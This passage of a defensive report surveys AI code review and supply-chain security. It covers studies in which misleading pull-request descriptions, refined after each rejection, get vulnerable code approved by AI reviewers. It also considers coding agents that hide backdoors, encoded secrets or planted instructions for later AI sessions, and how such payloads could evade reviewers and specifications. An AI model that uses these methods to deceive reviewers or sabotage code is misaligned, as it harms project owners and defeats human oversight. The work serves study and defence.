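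Larger studies outside code review also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they come from the same developer. More accurate models had more closely related errors, so using better models won't necessarily make a panel more diverse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

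In CyberDual's test with planted defects, 28 of 1,088 attacks got past all three reviewers. Based on each reviewer's miss rate under each set of conditions, about 4 would have done so if the misses were independent. The difference could come from shared training or from some attacks being harder for any reviewer to catch. The reviewers' misses overlapped most when attackers had the correct repair. In that case, the two Claude models mostly missed the same attacks. In long histories, the three reviewers mostly missed different attacks, so even a second Claude model helped.

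The risk may be greatest when the same model writes and reviews a change. Each reviewer in CyberDual missed its own model's long-history attacks slightly more often than the average attack: 28% against 24% for Sonnet 5, 19% against 17% for Opus 4.8, and 23% against 19% for GPT-6-Sol. Differences this small could be due to chance. They also concern a different problem from the one Zietsman describes, because these flaws are planted on purpose. The attacking model's advantage would come from predicting what a copy of itself is likely to overlook.

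Records from real projects don't yet show how much this matters. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI agents' reviews of other agents' work, but its data didn't identify the models or the true defects. A direct test would give the same planted defects to human reviewers, the model that wrote the code and a model from another vendor, and include enough harmless changes to measure each reviewer's false alarms.

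## Does the author's description of a change mislead AI reviewers?

Whoever writes a change normally also writes its code comments, commit messages and pull request description, so an AI reviewer reads the code together with the author's case for accepting it. Three studies from 2026 tested whether misleading text of this kind can get vulnerable code past an AI reviewer. False comments made little difference when they weren't adapted to the reviewer. Strong models also rejected most changes with misleading descriptions, while weaker models often approved them. But when attackers could rewrite the text after each rejection, they almost always got approval eventually.

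Unlike the planted instructions in a malicious AGENTS.md file, a misleading description doesn't tell the model to do anything, so a filter that looks for commands won't find it. Suppose a pull request for the recipe website deletes a check on who may edit a recipe, and the description claims that another part of the site already does the same check. An honest developer tidying up the code could make the same claim. The reviewer has to read the other part of the site to find out whether it is true.

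### One change, fifteen descriptions

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed 150 fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities, which brought the vulnerabilities back. They paired each resulting change with 15 misleading descriptions. The code was the same across all 15, so any difference in verdicts had to come from the description or from chance. The AI reviewers could read files and search the project, but their instructions did not mention security.

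This produced 2,250 pull requests. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, reviewed all of them, and the researchers kept the 1,062 that at least one had approved. Eight models, including the same two, then reviewed this harder set.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected at least about 70% of the changes under every kind of description. The weaker models rejected less than 40% under some kinds of description. Opus 4.7 also remarked on the apparent deception in about a quarter of its reviews, while no other model did so in more than a tenth.

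Claims about the rest of the project, or about events or software outside it, misled reviewers more than claims they could check against the changed lines. For example, if a description promises new tests and the change contains none, the reviewer can see that from the list of files. A reviewer may have no way to confirm a claim about outside events or software.

In many of the failures, the reviewer identified the deleted check, repeated the author's explanation of why deleting it was safe, and approved the change without looking for the protection that supposedly remained. Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake with a backdoor in a compiled program. Better knowledge of vulnerabilities wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the reviewer failed to check the explanation.

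Melo and colleagues excluded every pull request that both small models rejected, which removed more than half of the original 2,250 and left 1,062. Rejection rates would probably be higher on the full set. The selection is especially unfair to the two small models. At least one of them had accepted each remaining pull request, so if they had repeated their first verdicts exactly, their average rejection rate on this harder set could not have exceeded 50%, however well they had done on the full set.

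The benchmark also has no pull requests with a neutral description, so it can show that some descriptions mislead more than others, but not how much worse a misleading description is than a neutral one. It has no harmless changes either, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Rewriting the text until the reviewer approves

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more chances. They reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into private copies of 20 real projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes, and CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, reviewed the other 16. When the accompanying text only named the changed files, the two tools approved 4 of the 33 changes.

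The researchers first tested fixed templates of false claims in 264 combinations of claims and vulnerabilities. The templates got the attacker one additional approval, which disappeared when the researchers repeated the review five times. Some templates made the reviewer suspicious, and one change that had passed with neutral text failed with a misleading template.

They then had a language model write misleading text tailored to each change. The reviewers approved 15 of the 33 changes at the first attempt. After each rejection, the attacking model read the review and revised its text, up to ten times. In the end the reviewers approved 32 of the 33 changes, including all 17 that Claude Code reviewed. Since 4 had passed with neutral text, the misleading text changed the outcome for 28 of the remaining 29.

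The researchers also generated ten new texts for each of the 17 changes that had passed only after revision, without showing the attacking model any reviews. Only 7 of the 17 changes passed with at least one of the new texts. This supports the earlier suspicion that an attacker gains more from learning from each rejection than from simply trying again. A project may never see the failed attempts, because the attacker can test them on a private copy and submit only the version that passed.

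When the researchers repeated the reviews of changes that had passed, Claude Code approved them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. Requiring several approvals from the same tool would therefore stop some of these attacks, at least until attackers began testing their changes against several reviews too.

In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, Alexopoulos and colleagues reported lower success rates in two different settings. With a single attempt, misleading text succeeded in 12 of 34 cases (35%) that they had selected as difficult. With up to three revisions, it succeeded in 15 of 17 (88%). Both figures counted unclear verdicts as successes, while the later study counted only approvals. More generous scoring therefore doesn't explain the later study's higher rate, though its attackers had more attempts.

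The results apply to reviewers that mostly read code. The researchers refused Claude Code's requests to run code or install packages, and reviewers in CyberDual caught more attacks when they ran code. The attacker in the Claude Code tests also used the same model as the reviewer, which may have helped it guess which arguments would work. The researchers did not test the texts on people but expect human reviewers to find them suspicious.

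### Missing the flaw or hesitating to report it?

A false claim could stop a model from noticing a flaw, or it could make the model less willing to report anything. An earlier experiment in the same study helps separate these effects. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. They worded the request neutrally in one condition, and in another they firmly asserted that the file had no vulnerability of the relevant type.

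The assertion made GPT-4o-mini much less likely to flag files, but it didn't change how well the model understood the code. After the neutral request, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of the vulnerable files and 97% of the fixed ones. After the assertion, it flagged 4% of the vulnerable files and 2% of the fixed ones. It could hardly tell the two apart in either condition.

After the false claim was added, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 89% of the vulnerable files, down from 96%, and 71% of the fixed files, down from 88%. It therefore missed more vulnerabilities but distinguished the two groups slightly better. Some of the fixed files contained other real bugs, so not all of the flags on them were false alarms. The claim was also part of the reviewer's own instructions, which a model has more reason to rely on than a stranger's description.

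### Comments that made little difference

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. In the main comparison, eight models looked for vulnerabilities in each program both without comments and with comments that falsely described the code as safe.

The false comments lowered the catch rate for four models, raised it for three and left it unchanged for one. No change was larger than about five percentage points, and none was statistically significant. Across the five commercial models, there were 14 cases where a model missed a vulnerability it had caught in the bare code, and 13 where it caught one it had missed. Slight inconsistency in the models would produce roughly this result even if the comments had no effect.

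The differences between models were much larger. Without comments, the commercial models caught 89–96% of the vulnerabilities, and the three smaller models, which anyone can download, caught 53–72%. Thornton concludes that teams should worry less about deceptive comments than about flaws that are hard for models to detect regardless of comments, such as errors that depend on the timing of two events.

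With 100 programs, the experiment could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. The automatic scoring might also have hidden part of an effect, because it counted a vulnerability as caught if the model's answer contained any keyword from a list. A model could therefore get credit for repeating a term from the false comment. A check of 14 answers about programs with more elaborate false comments found one such case.

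### Why the results differ

| | Melo and colleagues | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | Title and description | Description, commit message and comments | Comments |
| Code | Changes to real projects | Changes to real projects | Programs of 15–60 lines |
| Reviewer's task | Approve or reject | Review under the project's own settings | List vulnerabilities |
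| Instructions mention security | No | Yes, in at least one project | Yes |
| Attempts | One | Up to 11 | One |
| Choice of cases | Approved by at least one of two small models | Known vulnerabilities in projects using the tools | Written for the study |

The number of attempts probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than any other factor. Claude Code and CodeRabbit resisted nearly all the fixed templates, just as the models in Thornton's experiment resisted fixed comments. But the two tools approved nearly all the same changes once the attacker could use their feedback. The studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest, since Thornton explicitly excluded attackers who adapt to a particular model.

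The amount of code matters too. In a 40-line program, the reviewer can usually check whether a comment is true by reading a few more lines, while in a real project the answer may be in another file. But the programs' short length can't fully explain why the false comments had little effect, because some of them referred to safeguards outside the program, which the models couldn't check.

Asking a reviewer to list vulnerabilities also calls for a different answer than asking it to approve or reject a change. Human volunteers found far more flaws when their instructions mentioned security, and the weaker models in *SEVRA-BENCH* might have done better with such instructions. But mentioning security isn't enough to stop an adaptive attacker. In one project in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code had instructions to check for vulnerabilities but still approved both vulnerable changes.

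A coding agent that writes one description and never learns the verdict works under conditions closest to those in *SEVRA-BENCH*. But many agents read review comments and revise their pull requests as part of their normal work, so they get the same feedback that the successful attackers had. An agent trying to hide a payload could use this feedback to improve its explanation without changing the payload. None of the three studies tested an agent in this position.

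### Judging the code before reading the description

The simplest defence is to hide the author's text from the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on the 32 changes that had received an approval. Removing only the description restored detection in 16 of them. When they removed the commit messages and comments as well, the tools approved only the 4 changes that had also passed with neutral text.

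Claude Code relied mainly on the description, but CodeRabbit still approved 11 of its 15 changes after the researchers removed the description. The commit message or the comments alone could be enough to mislead CodeRabbit. In the March version of the study, the researchers removed the description and gave the reviewer an explicit instruction, and they also saw detection recover almost completely. In the later version, removing the description was enough without the instruction.

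Thornton reached the opposite conclusion about comments and advises against removing them, mainly because DeepSeek Chat's catch rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. That drop is weak evidence. The comments were misleading, so removing them can't have deprived the model of much accurate information, and the drop is the same four-point difference that was not statistically significant in the main comparison.

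A reviewer can first examine the code without the author's description and record what looks dangerous, then read the description and try to verify each claim. On the recipe website, the reviewer would first note that the change deletes a check on who may edit a recipe. It would then look for the other check that the description mentions. If it found that check and confirmed that every edit passes through it, it could drop the objection. Otherwise it would keep the objection, however reasonable the description sounded.

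Melo and colleagues recommend the second step but haven't tested it. In their proposal, one stage lists the claims and another tests them against the code, the project's history or independent evidence. Thornton tested something similar to the combination. A model reviewed each program with and without comments, and the researchers kept everything it found in either review. This caught 20 of 57 vulnerabilities that the models had missed in a single review with misleading comments. Some of the gain may come from the second try, and keeping both sets of findings can only increase false alarms, which Thornton did not measure.

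Static analysis can give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the author. When Thornton gave the models a static analyser's warnings to verify, the models caught 27 of the same 57 vulnerabilities, the best result of the four defences in that study. But Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect the vulnerability in every program, so the warnings were much more helpful than they would be against a backdoor in valid code.

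### Verifying what the author claims

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PRGuard, a reviewer that treats everything a change's author controls as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests. It first states a specific suspected vulnerability, then checks whether the project's code supports each fact the suspicion depends on, reading files outside the change when necessary.

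Chen and colleagues compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit on 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real projects. Each tool blocked 10 of the 12 changes, but PRGuard identified the right vulnerability and supported it with evidence in all 10, while CodeRabbit did so in only 4. The comparison favours PRGuard because they had used it to find these vulnerabilities. The reason for a rejection still matters, because an author who receives the wrong one can fix the harmless problem the reviewer flagged and resubmit the change with the payload intact. The next description can then truthfully claim that the author has dealt with the reviewer's objection.

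Programs can verify some claims more reliably than a language model can. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of whether agents' pull requests contain evidence of verification, audited generated explanations. In 21 of 77 cases, a simple check found test files among the changed files despite a statement that the change added no test. A project can run that check automatically and give the reviewer the result.

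A claim that the agent ran the tests successfully is harder to check from the change alone. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose giving reviewers a summary of the agent's session that separates what the agent claims from what its tools recorded. The summary should also distinguish the project's own tests from scripts the agent wrote, since a script written to pass proves little. A reviewer could then check some claims it now has to take on trust, provided the agent can't edit the record.

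Checking the claims in a description doesn't reveal what the author left out. The coding agent in NVIDIA's demonstration didn't mention the delay it had added, so everything in its description could have been true. A reviewer also has to look for changed lines that the description doesn't explain, which is another reason to examine the code first.

### What the reviewer loses

Descriptions of code changes exist because they help honest people. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests and surveyed 64 developers, who particularly valued statements of a change's purpose and explanations of its code because these preserve the reasons for the change.

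An AI reviewer needs to know a change's purpose too, because the code alone can't show whether the owner asked for an exception such as a login for a support company. Without the description, the reviewer may also object to many changes that remove or relax a check for a good reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested removing the description only on successful attacks, so their results don't show how many false alarms this would cause.

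The reviewer could learn the purpose of a change from someone other than its author. When a developer gives a task to a coding agent, the developer's own request states what the change is for. Giving the reviewer this request instead of the agent's description would preserve much of the context. The request wouldn't explain the agent's technical choices, so the reviewer would still have to read and check the agent's reasons later. Project documentation can also help, but Chen and colleagues assume that everything already in the repository is trustworthy, which may be wrong if earlier sessions of the same agent wrote some of it.

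A false claim is also poor evidence of sabotage. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used an automatic score to look for mismatches between description and code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. The score marked 406 of them (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent. The score is rough. In a hand-checked sample, about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the real ones.

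Gong and colleagues classified by hand 432 full or partial mismatches between descriptions and code. In the largest group, 45%, the description included changes that the agent had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, as an agent hiding a payload would. Because malicious changes are probably far rarer than mismatches, almost every mismatch will be an ordinary error. A mismatch is still a good reason to ask for a correction, which is useful even if nobody meant to deceive.

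Removing comments creates another problem when the comments themselves are the payload. A reviewer that sees only a copy without comments will judge the code more independently but miss the payload, and the original file will still go into the repository. A person or another reviewer has to examine the comments separately and consider how they might affect a future reader.

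## What limits the damage when review misses something?

Even a reviewer who examines the code before reading its description will miss some payloads. Other measures can keep a payload from acting, reduce the harm it does, or give defenders another chance to find it. The table shows how each measure affects a payload already in approved source code.

| Measure | Latent backdoor | Encoded data | Text for a later AI session |
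|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the release from source | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Run-time limits | Can restrict what it does | No effect on a file outsiders can read | Can restrict what the session does |
| Formal verification | Rules it out if the specification covers it | No effect | No effect |
| Record of which agent wrote what | Narrows the search | Narrows the search | Narrows the search |
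| Scanning old code again | Another chance to find it | Another chance to find it | Another chance to find it |

### Thompson's compiler

Rebuilding helps against payloads that enter after review. For example, a corrupted compiler can add instructions that aren't in any source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how such a compiler could also hide its own corruption.

Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, first changed a compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the compiled program would accept an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change. Thompson therefore added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both changes into the new copy. After compiling and installing this compiler once, an attacker could restore the clean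 source. Every later compiler built from the clean source would still contain both changes, because the installed compiler would insert them again.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code. The same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, and even in a processor's microcode.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anybody can repeat it and get the same file, bit for bit. The publisher lists the source code, tools and instructions it used. Independent parties then build the program on their own machines and compare their results with the published file. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, this lets them agree on whether somebody has compromised a build. Rebuilding SolarWinds' Orion from the company's repository and comparing the files would have exposed its backdoor.

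A payload in the reviewed source goes into every copy, so all the copies match. Levsen (2026) points out in *reproduce.debian.net* that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly.

The check also depends on starting from the right source. In xz, the altered script was in the release package, so anyone who rebuilt from that package would have reproduced the backdoor. Somebody must also compare the package with the repository. Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that does this by matching a package's contents to the project's history. Its developers tested it on 2,984 Python packages. Matching by version label seemed to work for 85% of them, but the failures would have left auditors with more than 10.3 million commits to examine, which VCAligner cut to under 65,000.

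### How widely can people rebuild software?

The Linux distribution Debian now requires packages to be reproducible. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that are no longer reproducible, from the collection that becomes the next release, though the team can grant exceptions. Levsen reported that rebuilds matched 97.2% of the next release's packages for ordinary PCs. Reproducible Builds counted 95.4% in a harder test that deliberately varies the build conditions.

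The figures are much lower on registries where developers build packages themselves and upload the result. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries using only public information. The table covers the packages that had no signed record of how they were built. A rebuilt package counts as a match if it differs from the published one only in harmless ways, such as dates and documentation. The last column is the product of the first two.

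| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Even these figures are too favorable, because Solarin and colleagues left out packages that did not link to a public repository. Most failures they examined had ordinary causes, such as a different version of a build tool. A failed match is therefore a useful warning in Debian, where it is rare, but of little use for an npm package.

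The figures are even lower when the files must be identical. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, rebuilt popular Python packages with two tools. With one tool, 15.4% of the rebuilt packages were identical to the published ones, and with the other, 19.1% were. When they ignored harmless differences, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from matching source were equivalent.

Software gets harder to rebuild as it ages. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible when published. It could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those builds matched the published app, so about 78% of the versions were still reproducible. The main obstacle was missing dependencies.

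### Diverse double-compiling

Reproducible builds alone don't defeat Thompson's attack, because everyone who builds with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted program. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* describes a check that uses a second compiler.

In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. The defender then takes these steps:

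1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, whose machine instructions will normally differ from the suspect's but which should behave as the source says.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is faithful to its source, it and the new compiler must produce identical output from identical input, so the result of the second step will match the suspect. If the suspect contains Thompson's two changes, the result will lack them and will not match.

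The check requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler must also be free of hidden changes that affect this test, though it may be malicious in other ways. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted.

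Passing the test shows only that the compiler's source accurately describes the compiler. Wheeler gives the example of a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly added usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled, and says the test typically couldn't detect this. If a coding agent put a backdoor into a compiler's source and reviewers approved it, the compiler could still pass.

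### Limits on running programs

Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. The recipe website's search function needs to read recipes but not passwords, so the owner can give it a database account that can't read the password table. A latent backdoor in the search function then can't read passwords through that account, whatever triggers it.

The login page is harder to restrict because it has to give people access to accounts. Least privilege won't stop it from letting in anyone who enters the one special name, but the owner can limit what a single login allows, for example by requiring a second person's approval before anyone downloads the customer list.

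Network restrictions can limit a program to contacting a short list of addresses, which stops a backdoor from sending stolen data to an attacker's server or downloading more code from it. But a login page has to respond to visitors, so a backdoor in it can still give an attacker the owner's account over an ordinary connection.

These limits work best when the program can't change them. Jia Tan's typo in xz disabled Landlock, a restriction the program was meant to place on itself. A coding agent that can edit permission settings could loosen them in the same pull request as its payload. A project should therefore require separate approval for changes to those settings.

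Monitoring compares what a program does, such as which files it opens and which addresses it contacts, with a record of its normal behaviour. A latent backdoor is inactive during recording, so its first action may stand out. Monitoring can then only shorten the attack, because the backdoor has already begun to act. A payload that has been active since the first day will look normal because its behaviour is part of the record.

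Run-time limits don't stop an outsider from reading data encoded in a public repository, because the outsider can read the file without running the program. Restricting what the coding agent can access helps more. An agent that never had the site's database password can't hide it in a list of sample searches. Changing passwords regularly also makes an old hidden password useless.

Text addressed to a later AI session can do less harm if that session has no passwords, no network access and no permission to publish. Limited permissions also protected Datadog in the attack on its repositories. But a session needs no special access to follow an instruction to skip a folder during a security check, so these limits don't prevent that.

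### What a proof can exclude

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, the proof covers every input the specification allows.

Suppose the specification for the recipe site's login page says that an account opens if the visitor enters the right password. The version with the special name meets this requirement, because the right password still works. The specification must also say that an account opens *only* if the password is right. Then there can be no valid proof that the version with the backdoor meets the specification. This is true however rare the trigger is, so a proof could rule out even a backdoor that random tests would miss because it responds only to a secret cryptographic key.

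The proof doesn't cover parts of the site that the specification leaves out. If the specification covers the login page but not the password-reset page, there can still be a backdoor in the password-reset page. A specification of the program's results doesn't restrict the comments, so they can still contain text meant for a later AI session. The choice of names in the code can also still encode data, even if automatic formatting has removed it from the layout.

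Few projects have used formal verification because writing proofs by hand is laborious, although it would be easier for a code base as small as Pvote's. AI is quickly reducing this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could take formal specifications and write code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which are systems for writing verified programs. On a narrower test of Dafny verification, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

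### When AI writes the specification

A wrong proof does little harm, because the verifier rejects it. A wrong specification is more dangerous, because the verifier does not check it. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a correct specification helps. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 real issues from public software projects. Without a specification, its fixes passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues, but only 58.2% survived when AI auditors searched for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the correct one.

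When the researchers supplied a correct specification, 94–96% of the fixes passed the tests, and nearly all of those also came with a valid proof. Some of the gain came from the specification showing which functions to change. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered just part of the required behaviour. An agent that wanted to protect a payload could leave the relevant function out of the specification, and the omission would look like the most common honest mistake.

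The proofs in this study also relied on assumptions about functions that the fix used but didn't change. The researchers tested these assumptions on many inputs, but such tests could miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. A later session's proof could therefore fail to cover a payload inserted in an earlier session.

A high verification rate doesn't necessarily mean that the programs produce the right results. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result must be. The method's instructions hadn't asked for one, so Dafny had mainly checked properties such as whether the program would finish.

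Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter system, which ties every proof to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but if the specification requires only a result of at least zero, a program that always returns zero will pass.

Deriving the specification from the code is particularly risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that matched the original requirement. When verification wrongly approved a program, the specification more often repeated the program's mistake than was too loose. A specification derived from backdoored code could similarly describe the backdoor as intended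 behaviour.

A safer approach is to write the specification from the developer's request and stop the coding agent from changing it. *AxDafny* (2026), a system for generating verified code, treats the specification as trusted and checks whether the model has altered it or used a shortcut that lets the proof pass without showing that the code meets the specification.

### A verified compression library

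AI-written proofs now go beyond small exercises. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a compression library that Claude Code contributed to in about 660 sessions over two months. The library's main theorem is that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original exactly.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the library's own code after 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs. The tests did reveal two bugs outside the proofs. One was a way to make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs rely on. The main theorem would not exclude a backdoor like the one in xz either, since that backdoor left compression working normally and entered through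 the build.

The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of its proof checker, so users can check an important proof with more than one, much as Wheeler uses a second compiler. According to the newsletter Computer Things, bugs in the checker are far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong, such as a specification that leaves out the important property.

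### Records of which agent wrote what

Build provenance is a record of the source and process behind a release. Solarin and colleagues found signed provenance records for only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Some records contained the wrong source version because they listed the commit that started an automatic release process, which then changed the files and made a new commit before publishing the package. A genuine record doesn't show that a package is safe, since the Miasma attackers released malicious packages with valid signatures.

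Authorship provenance identifies the person or agent that wrote each line. It can make the search for a payload much smaller, though it doesn't stop any kind of payload. Suppose a company learns that one version of a coding model was poisoned for two months. With good records, it can list every line the model wrote in that period and examine those first, instead of having to search all its code.

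An "AI-authored" label alone won't narrow the search much at a company where agents write 90% of the pull requests. The record should include the model's version, the session and the files the agent read, so that investigators can also trace the effects of a planted instruction file. The software that runs the agent should write the record and store it where the agent can't edit it. Even then, people and other agents will rewrite some of the code, and a payload may survive in lines now attributed to someone else.

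### Scanning old code again

An attacker who can submit many changes needs only one to get past review. Once a payload is in the repository, though, the defender can search for it repeatedly and needs to find it only once. Suppose a backdoor will activate in a year and the project's owners scan all their code every three months. If each scan has an independent 40% chance of finding the backdoor, the chance that all four miss it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

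Repeated scans by the same reviewer are unlikely to be independent, since Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict every time it repeated a review. A newer or different model should help more, given how quickly the best agents improved in the tests by Yang, He and colleagues. But those tests used pull requests, and scanning a whole project is a different task. Reviewers in CyberDual caught fewer planted flaws when they had more surrounding code to read, though a full scan could reveal a flaw spread across several small changes.

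Rescanning can find all three kinds of payload, but only if the reviewer looks for them. A scan for security bugs may miss a strange list of sample searches or an odd rule in an instruction file. The scan should also cover the repository's history, because outsiders can still read data in deleted files there. Each scan will also produce false alarms, so the team should record which findings it has already investigated.

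Attackers can scan public code with the same models defenders use. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* argues that the cost of finding security bugs is falling fast, which makes delay riskier for defenders. An attacker who finds a forgotten backdoor could use it even if the agent that wrote it never does.

A later scan can't undo harm already done. Defenders can remove a backdoor set to trigger on a certain date at any time before then, but encoded data may do its damage the first time an outsider reads it, and reading a public file leaves no trace in the repository. If a scan finds a hidden password, the owners should assume that somebody has already read it, replace the password and check what it gave access to.
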